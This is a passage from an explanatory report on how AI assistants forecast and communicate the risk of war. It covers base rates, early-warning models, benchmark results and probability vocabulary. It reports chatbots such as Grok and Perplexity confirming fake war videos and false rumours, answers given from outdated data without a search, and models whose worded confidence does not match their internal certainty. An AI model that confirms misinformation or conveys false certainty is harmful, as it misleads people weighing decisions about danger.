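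Some evidence suggests that explicit counting helps. Metaculus surveyed developers of the bots in its autumn 2025 tournament and found that 40% of those with top-15 bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of those in the bottom half of the prize winners. Among the winners, this practice correlated with score at 0.38 (p = 0.032). About a third of winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved, while none of the developers who didn't win prizes did. Only 39 developers answered, and those who calculated base rates may have been more careful in other ways, so the survey can't show that the calculation itself raised their scores.

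### What early-warning models add

Statistical early-warning models do this kind of counting for many places at once. ViEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and PRIO, forecasts monthly deaths from state-based conflict in each country up to three years ahead. It makes similar forecasts for small squares of land in Africa and the Middle East. ACLED's CAST forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each country over the next six months. Both use past data to identify which conditions tend to come before violence, and recent violence is usually among the most informative.

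An assistant can use these forecasts as base rates that already account for the country and its recent trend, and should adjust them only for news that the models didn't have. If CAST's data already include last month's battles, raising its forecast because of those battles would count them twice. The assistant should also check the units, since a forecast of 40 violent events is different from a forecast of 40 deaths, and neither number is a probability of war.

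Statistical models are less useful for predicting a first war between two states, because there are few such wars to train on and two countries at peace have no recent fighting to use as a predictor. The forecaster has to go back to rivalries and disputes instead. For civil wars and insurgencies already under way, however, even a very simple statistical model can be competitive with a language model.

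### Language models against a simple regression

Nemkova (2026) tested this in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* on 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. The task was to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. Each country had 74 monthly cases. The earliest 60% of cases were used to train the statistical model, and the remaining 660 were the test set. Deaths exceeded the threshold in 132 of these test cases, or 20%.

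The language models were Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, the same two older models that Nemkova and Indukuri used. The main test gave them only the country's name and the dates, and required a yes or no answer. Nemkova compared them with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. It used eleven measurements of recent violence, such as total deaths, the number of events and whether the trend was rising, but did not include which country they came from. Nemkova also tried a rule that needed no training, which gave a warning whenever deaths in the past two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before.

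The main score was F1, which combines the share of warnings that proved right with the share of escalations that a method caught. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The regression scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333. A method that warned of escalation every time would also score 0.333. When Nemkova gave the language models ACLED's event counts for three earlier months, Llama's score fell to 0.252 and GPT-4o's to 0.168.

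| Method | Warnings | Warnings that proved right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in every case | 660 | 132 | 20% |
| Two-week trend rule | 149 | 43 | 29% |
| Regression | 256 | 78 | 30% |
| Llama, country and dates only | 456 | 110 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 273 | 68 | 25% |
| Llama with event counts | 201 | 42 | 21% |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 154 | 24 | 16% |

With the event counts, GPT-4o's warnings were right less often than random ones would have been. The regression did better, but 70% of its warnings were false alarms and it missed 54 of the 132 escalations.

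Nemkova concludes that the language models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and the results for individual countries support this. Given only a country's name and the dates, Llama gave the same answer every month for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. Llama predicted escalation every month in Myanmar, Yemen and Ukraine, and never in Lebanon or Colombia. It correctly predicted the October 2023 escalation in Israel, but only because it predicted escalation there in all 30 months. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in Israel, so it missed this one.

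The study links these tendencies to news coverage. Nemkova divided the number of English-language articles about each country by the number of violent events there, and found 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, but only 53 escalated. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, five of which escalated. Uneven training data is a plausible cause, but Nemkova had no access to that data and could not confirm this. The regression still had some predictive power in the least-covered countries, where it caught 34 of the 53 escalations with 117 warnings, so thin records alone don't explain the language models' failure.

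The main test's result was almost inevitable, though, because a model given only "Yemen" and a date has little to use except general information about Yemen, unless it memorized events from that month in training. The yes-or-no format made this worse because a forecaster who put the chance at 25% every month would be close to calibrated for Yemen but would have to give the same answer each time. The study therefore measures discrimination and can't show whether the models' probabilities would have been calibrated.

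The test with added evidence is more informative, because the models then had a trend to use and used it badly. The comparison with the regression was still uneven, because the regression had data on deaths as well as events, covering the 30 days just before the forecast. The language models got three monthly totals of events from before that period. Event counts did help in the most-covered countries, where GPT-4o predicted three of the five escalations with them and none without them, but it also raised 24 false alarms.

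Nemkova tested no reasoning models, gave no model news search or worked examples, and warns against applying the results beyond the test conditions. Current systems may well read such figures correctly. An assistant with recent conflict data can still take the easy precaution of calculating the trend, or running a simple statistical model in code, instead of judging the numbers by eye.

### Why the assistant has to search

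An AI assistant can get a base rate from its training data, but usually not the new evidence needed to update it. *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, within hours of American forces seizing him in January 2026. The version it used had training data only up to September 2024, and it denied that the United States had invaded or that anyone had captured Maduro. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, two days after the raid. The developer was unlikely to have retrained the model in the meantime, so the researchers attribute the first error to a failure to search.

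AI assistants don't search the web for every question, because searching costs money and slows the reply. The software that triggers searches can miss questions that need one. An assistant that hasn't searched may rely on outdated information and estimate the chance of an attack that took place yesterday. Metaculus's review of forecasting research cites a live test in which turning off web search made one system's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, 3.6 times as high. Bot developers in Metaculus's tournaments also report that their systems sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain forecast.

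An AI assistant can get facts wrong even when it searches for them. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to check what they were seeing. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, examined 312 replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Some replies contradicted each other within the same minute. Before X attached a correction written by its users, 31% of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Accuracy improved once Grok could cite the correction, but some replies still called the footage real.

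When asked about another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited real reports of Iranian strikes from CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN as evidence that the video was real. Those reports made the error more convincing, but they showed only that such damage was possible.

Another false claim was that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. According to Al-Monitor (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the X accounts of both Grok and the search assistant Perplexity had confirmed the rumour. Anyone who believed it would have treated Chinese military aid as strong evidence that the war would draw in other powers, and the error would have distorted their forecast even if they calculated it correctly.

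An assistant can give a doubtful report less weight instead of ignoring it. In the worked example, the estimate was 1% without the field hospitals and 9% with them. If there is an even chance that someone invented the report, and an invented report has no bearing on the risk, the estimate should be about 5%, halfway between the two. The assistant should also tell the user that the figure depends on an unconfirmed report. During the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, some chatbots acknowledged what they could not verify. Grok consistently did so for a viral claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. NPR tried several chatbots on images of the war, and MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* reports that Claude said it could not authenticate them. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said one image was not from that war but linked it to the wrong military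 operations.

These errors date from 2025, but chatbots were still making major errors in 2026. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting claims to leading chatbots that February and recorded 39 major errors in five months, including misidentifying pictures as being from Iran or Israel. The charity chose claims it was already investigating, so its count is weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions.

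### Few cases, changing conditions and extreme wars

Critics of base rates for war point out that 75 wars in nearly two centuries is a small sample, and that narrower classes may contain no wars. Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals have been through 20 crises without a war. The observed rate is zero, but a true rate of 14% per crisis would still produce 20 peaceful outcomes in a row about one time in twenty. A common correction, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, adds one imaginary war and one imaginary peaceful outcome to the record. The estimated chance of war per crisis is then 1 in 22, or about 5%.

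A forecaster with a small sample should give a wide range and should not answer 0%. Crises between the same two governments are also correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. Counting is still useful, because a forecaster who refuses to count has to choose a number or a word on some other basis. If the narrow class has only a few cases, the rate in a wider class can show whether the answer is reasonable. Here, 5% is close to the rate for militarised disputes in general.

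A stronger objection is that base rates change. Interstate conflicts rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most since 1946. A forecaster who used the 2023 figure for 2025 would have started with a quarter of the right rate. In the worked example, a fourfold error in the base rate is the difference between a final estimate of 5% and one of 17%.

Giving recent years more weight helps, but three years are too few to establish a trend. The conflicts of 2025 were also connected. Israel was fighting Iran and Syria, and Pakistan was in conflict with India and Afghanistan, so the count of eight partly reflects a few countries with several enemies. A forecaster can calculate one estimate from the long-run rate and another from the recent rate, and report both if they differ much. This is more important for an AI assistant, because a model trained mostly on text from before 2024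 may underestimate how common wars between states have become.

The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb raise a different problem in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). The sizes of wars have a heavy tail, meaning a few enormous wars account for much of the total death toll. An average from such data is unreliable, because the largest possible war has probably not happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb analysed two thousand years of conflicts and estimated that the true average death toll is at least three times the average in the historical record. They also found no good evidence that the decades without a world war since 1945 reflect a lasting decline in the risk.

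A single war can greatly raise the average death toll across conflicts. In UCDP's figures for 2025, Russia's war against Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths, about 62% of all battle-related deaths that year. The average for all 65 state-based conflicts was about 2,400 deaths. Without that war, it would have been about 900.

This is a serious objection to forecasting the size of a war from past averages. It is a much weaker objection to estimating whether fighting will pass a fixed threshold, because a conflict with 25 deaths and one with 94,700 each count once. Cirillo and Taleb also found that the gaps between very large wars looked roughly memoryless, so a long peace made the next war neither more nor less likely. This supports the formula in the worked example, because a steady yearly risk implies the same thing. The low threshold makes the estimate possible but also less informative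 to the user, because a 5 to 10% chance of fighting that kills at least 25 people covers both a border clash and a war that destroys cities.

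## Choosing between words and numbers

The worked example ended with a 5 to 10% chance of fighting by 30 June. An assistant could give the user those figures, or write that fighting is "very unlikely" or "possible". The user will act on the probability they infer from the answer, which may be far from the assistant's estimate. American intelligence officers ran into this problem in 1951, and agencies still handle it in different ways.

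### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA estimator, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent described the exchange in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

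Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. One said about 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. Kent wondered how many of their 28 earlier estimates they had also agreed to while meaning different odds.

Sherman Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart matching phrases to probabilities. They first tried to give each of 11 phrases a probability, but their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five levels.

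| Phrase | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned adding modifiers to it such as "serious" or "distinct". An assistant could follow the same rule, but it would rarely need "possible" for questions about war, because similar past cases nearly always give a rough rate.

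Kent also saw that "unlikely" can mislead when the event is grave. A 30% chance of war is alarming, but a reader told that war is "unlikely" will probably feel reassured. Stacking hedges can also make the odds unclear. If "we believe" and "likely" each stand for 75%, then "we believe it is likely" could mean 75% of 75%, or 56%. Kent's solution was to use "likely" to state the odds and treat "we believe" as mere politeness. A user who reads that war "seems somewhat likely, though it may not happen" has no such rule for working out the odds.

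Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", thought language about the future could convey only a general impression and that his chart gave it a false precision. He conceded their point that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. The agencies never adopted the chart. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

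### The American and British tables

Agencies returned to Kent's idea in the mid-2000s, partly because of the misleading intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. American analysts now use the table in ICD 203, ODNI's standards directive. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets their standards. The British figures below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

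| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
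| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The tables differ most just below 50%. A 40% chance of war is "unlikely" in the American table and a "realistic possibility" in the British one, which has no term for exactly 50%. The American ranges share endpoints, so an analyst can call a 20% chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, criticised similar gaps in an older British table because analysts might adjust an estimate to fit a term.

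The word for an estimate of 5 to 10% depends on which table is used. An American analyst would call it "very unlikely". In Kent's chart it would be "almost certainly not", and in the British table most of the range falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely".

Britain's Defence Intelligence uses terms with defined probabilities in its public updates on Russia's war against Ukraine, but some readers have never seen the definitions. An assistant that finds "realistic possibility" in one of those updates should tell the user that the phrase means about 40 to 50%. The assistant's own probability words are harder to interpret, because it and the user haven't agreed on definitions and it learned the words from writers who meant different things by them.

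### What readers take the words to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines "unlikely" as a probability of less than 33%, "likely" as more than 66% and "very likely" as more than 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey of almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the writers had in mind. In all 25 samples, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the writers intended.

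Some participants saw the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", while others saw only the word and could look up its range in the table. Those who saw the range beside the word came closer to the official meanings, distinguished the terms better and agreed more with one another. This held across languages.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with ODNI's table and 924 members of the public. Participants read eight statements from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, they gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability that the report's writers meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four ways of seeing the definitions.

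| How participants could see the definition | Average overlap with ODNI's range | Best estimates inside ODNI's range |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the pointer is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is the part the two ranges share, divided by everything they cover together. If ODNI defines a term as 5 to 20% and a reader answers 1 to 15%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

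The link and the pop-up helped little, partly because only about half of the people who had them used them. Ranges in brackets helped much more. Some of that improvement was almost automatic, because readers could copy the range, but 18% of best estimates still fell outside it.

Readers disagreed more about the negative terms. Their best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". The forecast probability of a new war is usually low, so an assistant that relies on words will often need the ones that readers understand least consistently.

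No simple correction would fix this, because studies differ in how extreme readers take the words to be. In Wintle and colleagues' study, readers put "unlikely" at 29% on average and "likely" at 73%, both more extreme than the midpoints of ODNI's ranges. In one of the climate studies, the averages were 44% and 54%, so readers barely distinguished the two words.

*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, by Mandel and Irwin, describes a later experiment that tested whether the word is needed at all. The researchers showed 1,202 people online an invented intelligence forecast about whether a group of displaced civilians would survive. The forecast used a NATO table in which "unlikely" means 10 to 40% and "likely" means 60 to 90%. Some people saw only the word, some saw the word and its range, and others saw only the range.

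Among participants who had read the full NATO table beforehand, average overlap was 40% with the word alone, 75% with the range alone and 72% with both, so adding the word to the range didn't improve understanding. The study measured overlap more leniently than Wintle and colleagues did, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. With the word alone, the typical estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Nearly a quarter of these readers answered exactly 50%, perhaps to indicate that they didn't know.

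Professionals also misread official terms. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart linking people to an insurgent group. Each link was labelled with an English probability term, and participants estimated the chance that the person belonged to the group. Their median answers for "unlikely" (30%) and "likely" (70%) fit the British PHIA table well. But their median for "remote chance", which PHIA defines as 5% at most, was 30%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%. Their median for "realistic possibility" was 60%, above PHIA's range for that term.

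The median participant therefore took a "remote chance" to be three times as probable as something "highly unlikely" (10%), although PHIA ranks "remote chance" lower. Like many users of AI assistants, the participants were not native English speakers and did not have the table in front of them.

One possible remedy is to redefine the words to match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built tables from the probabilities that people attach to the terms, and readers understood these tables better than the official ones. In the climate data, the share of readers' interpretations that matched the definitions rose from 26% to around 40%, so most still did not match.

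### Where to put the number

When a forecast gives both a word and a number, their order affects how people interpret it. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When "unlikely" stood alone or came first, people more often applied the statement to outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the possible range, because they took "unlikely" to describe things that don't happen. When the number came first, their errors were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct answer.

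If an assistant uses both a word and a number, "about a 20% chance, so unlikely" is safer than "unlikely, about 20%". The number should also be the assistant's own estimate, not the range that defines the term. "Very unlikely (5–20%)" would be equally correct for estimates of 6% and 19%. Budescu recommends that climate scientists give a range every time they use such a term, and narrow it when their evidence allows. An assistant that estimates 5–10% can give that range.

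### The case for numbers

A decision often depends on how large a probability is, which a comparison or a vague word can't convey. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) discuss General Stanley McChrystal's report on sending more American troops to Afghanistan. Even if an action offers the best chance of success, that chance may be too small to justify it, and McChrystal's report did not explicitly address whether the improvement would justify sending the troops. Similarly, a family near a border can't judge whether the added safety justifies leaving if an assistant says only that leaving would be "safer".

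Numbers also preserve more of a forecaster's information than words do. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues including Mellers and Tetlock, tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The researchers sorted the percentages into verbal categories, including the seven that American analysts use, replaced each percentage with a single value for its category, and scored the forecasts again. Accuracy consistently fell, and not only for extreme probabilities or questions about the near future.

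The arithmetic of the Brier score explains why. If an event has a true probability of p and the forecaster reports q instead, the expected score gets worse by

(p − q)²

Suppose an analyst thinks a war has a 22% chance, writes "unlikely", and the reader takes the middle of ODNI's range, 32.5%. The expected penalty is 0.105², or about 0.011. A 43% forecast described with the same word would be off by the same amount in the other direction, and the reader couldn't tell which of the two wars was about twice as likely. The study's method assumes that readers interpret each word the same way. Real readers disagree about what the words mean, so the loss in practice should be larger.

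For rare events, the Brier score understates how much is lost by replacing a number with words. If an assistant says "almost no chance" instead of 1% and a reader takes that to mean 3%, the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0004. But the reader's estimate of the risk has tripled, and for a nuclear attack the difference between 1% and 3% could change what a government or a family decides to do.

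### Objections to numbers

Kent's critics and today's British analysts object that numbers look more precise than the evidence behind them. PHIA says it uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst argues that neither people nor AI can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and proposes replacing ODNI's seven categories with four. According to the article, analysts rarely use the official table.

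In ODNI's table, "unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 points, so the table mostly doesn't require five-point precision. The 2018 study is also direct evidence against using fewer categories, at least for skilled forecasters. An assistant can avoid false precision by rounding or giving a range. A range such as "roughly 5 to 10%" is no more precise than a defined phrase, and the reader can see its limits.

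The objection is stronger when the forecaster has little skill. If a model's probabilities are no more accurate than the base rate, as with the older models in the tests on Sudan, Ethiopia and other conflicts, the difference between its forecasts of 22% and 27% is meaningless. That is a reason to round more heavily rather than use a word, which would only hide the lack of skill.

Some critics worry that asking for numbers makes the judgment itself worse. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive percentages are poorly calibrated and tend towards overconfidence. In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman and colleagues found that expressing estimates as numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. In Friedman's later study of NATO officials, however, using words instead didn't help. Both results are about people,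 and a model may behave differently.

In the same 2017 experiments, participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This was the opposite of the fear being tested, that officials would take a precise number too seriously and act rashly.

The choice of words can sway decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain". Other people gave the two phrases the same probability. Choosing between "there is some possibility of war" and "war is quite uncertain" could similarly affect whether someone decides to leave. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which words conveyed an implied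 recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the reverse.

Experiments have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers, which weakens preference as an argument for words. Writers may prefer words because readers can't easily check them. Canadian analysts told a researcher they worried that managers would use numbers to grade their performance.

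Vagueness also helps a writer persuade. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024), participants communicated numerical estimates to other people, and those with an incentive to sway the reader used imprecise language strategically. Someone who knows the chance is 57% but wants it to sound higher can write "probable" without lying.

Neither words nor numbers consistently make a forecaster more credible. Collins and Mandel found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability, readers judged those who used numbers more credible if the event happened, and those who used words more credible if it didn't. For high probabilities, the format made no difference.

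Analysts' resistance to numbers can fade as they use them. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added scores out of ten to its probability terms, writing for example that an offensive war was "very unlikely (1/10)". According to an account summarised by Wintle and colleagues, staff at first feared that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgments analysts were making.

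### How people respond to an assistant's certainty

Most of this evidence concerns human writers. Two studies have tested how the wording of an AI system's answer changes what people believe, though neither used forecasts of war.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from what they believed was an AI search engine. When the system hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A hedge can therefore reduce misplaced trust even when it gives no definite probability.

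Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

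This suggests that a long account of troop movements and alliances may make a 10% forecast sound firmer than it is. Putting the number near the beginning might limit the effect. The assistant could also reasonably write "my estimate is about 10%", so that users do not mistake a judgment for a measurement, as the Canadian staff feared their readers would. However, the medical and trivia questions had known answers, and people may be more suspicious of predictions from the start.

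### Stating likelihood and analytic confidence together

Dhami cites a review of 379 declassified American intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994, which found that analysts confused likelihood with analytic confidence. Only 4% of the estimates contained a numerical probability, and 18% did not indicate how uncertain the forecast was. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence terms without explaining them. Congress then ordered reviews of how analysts express uncertainty, and a 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence and give reasons for it.

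British analysts now rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it.

That statement is more useful than the rating to someone asking an AI assistant about a war. "A 10% chance, with low confidence" could make the user think that the assistant has given two probabilities, or that the real chance is below 10%. To follow ODNI's rule against putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, the assistant can give the event, date and probability in one sentence and describe the evidence in the next, without using the word "confidence". It could write, "I put the chance of fighting by 30 June at about 5 to 10%. That rests mostly on how often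 rival states have fought, and on one report of field hospitals that I could not confirm."

A range can again blur the distinction between an event's probability and the quality of the evidence. In the worked example, "5 to 10%" reflects doubt about the base rate, so its width partly indicates how good the evidence is. The assistant should say what the width represents, and add a single best figure if the user needs one for a decision. A very wide range, such as 0 to 60%, is little more informative than the word "possible".

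An assistant should also count its doubt about weak evidence only once. If it doubts the report of field hospitals, it has already moved its estimate towards the base rate. If it then adds a general warning that the forecast is unreliable, the user may discount the risk a second time and treat a 5% chance of war as none. The assistant can prevent this by stating that the estimate already allows for doubt about the report.

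## Whether a model's words match its own estimate

An answer about war can mislead a user in three ways. The assistant's estimate may be wrong, its words may not match the estimate, and the user may misunderstand the words. Suppose war follows 10% of crises like the one the user asks about. An assistant that estimates 30% has made a forecasting error. If it then writes that war is "likely", its words don't match its estimate. A user who takes "likely" to mean 90% has also misunderstood the word.

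A model's uncertainty is faithful when the certainty its words convey matches the certainty measured in the model itself. An assistant that estimates 30% and writes "about 30%" is faithful even if 10% would have been more accurate. To check for faithfulness, researchers first have to find out what the model's estimate was.

### Three ways to measure a model's certainty

One method uses the scores that a model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next. Suppose a researcher asks whether two countries will fight by 30 June and allows only "yes" or "no". The softmax formula turns the scores of those two tokens into probabilities:

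probability of "yes" = e^(score of "yes") / (e^(score of "yes") + e^(score of "no"))

If "no" scores 2.2 points higher than "yes", the model has a 10% chance of writing "yes". That probability may differ from the chance of war the model would state if asked. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction in medicine, between next-word probability and a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before any test.

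Another method measures agreement across repeated answers and doesn't require access to the model's internal scores. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked a model the same question 20 more times and had another model count the answers that contradicted the original. If an assistant says that two armies last fought in 1999, and eight of 20 new answers give a different year, its confidence in the original answer is 60%.

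Researchers can also reword the question each time. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) did this in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, using small models and settled facts, such as where a person died. Averaging a model's probabilities over five wordings gave better-calibrated probabilities than using a single wording. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 11.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

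The simplest way to get a model's own estimate is to ask it for a number, which users can do themselves. But the model writes that number the same way it writes any other text, so the number may not reflect the probabilities behind the answer.

### Agreement about a future event

Agreement among a model's answers is a rough guide to the chance that an answer about a settled fact is correct. If half of the answers say 1999 and half say 2003, at most half can be right. Yona and colleagues used only questions with a single correct answer. A question about whether a war will start next month has no answer yet, so agreement is harder to interpret.

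A forecaster who puts the chance of war at 10% and may answer only yes or no should say no every time. Twenty such answers would all agree, even though the forecaster still sees a 10% chance of war. A forecaster who puts the chance at 60% should say yes every time, which would make war look certain. Agreement among a model's repeated answers would match its estimate only if it answered yes at a rate equal to the probability it assigns to war, and nothing in its training guarantees that.

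Asking for percentages avoids this problem. But if an assistant says "about 10%" in 20 separate conversations, the agreement shows only that its estimate is stable.

### How far the measurements disagree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They gave 30 open models eight tasks with fixed answer choices and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. The correlation between the two measures across the questions in a task averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

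The correlation between averages for whole tasks and models was higher, at 0.48. A developer who looked only at averages could therefore think the stated scores were informative, even though they barely distinguished one question from another.

The main reason is that the values bunch together, and a measure that hardly varies can't track another one. Smaller models without assistant training often gave scores around 8 or 10 whatever the question. Larger models with that training often had token probabilities close to 100%.

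Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the stated scores but weakened their link to the token probabilities. Telling models to base their scores on those probabilities made no significant difference.

The confidence numbers given on request still had some value. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every answer counted equally and 78.3% when answers with higher stated confidence counted more.

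Certainty is harder to measure in models that write out long reasoning, because it can change along the way. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured it at each step using token probabilities, the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), and agreement among ten alternative continuations from the same point. It then compared each measure with how decisive the step sounded, and found correlations of 0.45 for token probabilities, 0.21 for hidden states and 0.16 for agreement. A study that used only one of these measures could have concluded that the wording followed the model's certainty moderately well or hardly at all, depending on which it chose.

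Gani and colleagues also found that training a model to reason can make it sound more hesitant without making it less certain. After such training, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. If larger assistants behave the same way, a user who sees "wait, let me reconsider" in an assistant's reasoning about a crisis can't conclude that its estimate has become less certain.

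### Scoring the match between words and certainty

Yona and colleagues also introduced the usual score for faithful uncertainty. A judge, which is another language model, rates how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1. The score is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose the assistant's confidence that the armies last fought in 1999 is 0.6. If it states the year flatly, the answer's decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.6. If it writes "probably in 1999" and the judge rates the decisiveness of that wording at 0.6, the faithfulness is 1. Needless hedging also lowers the score. If the assistant's confidence is 1 but the judge rates its wording at 0.3, the faithfulness is 0.3.

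To compare models, researchers average the score so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5. In the 2024 tests, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models didn't hedge at all without special instructions, so they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but the models still hedged some answers they were confident in and stated uncertain ones without hedging.

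*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests to express uncertainty. More elaborate prompts improved the scores further, but Gani and colleagues found almost no gain from similar prompts in reasoning models.

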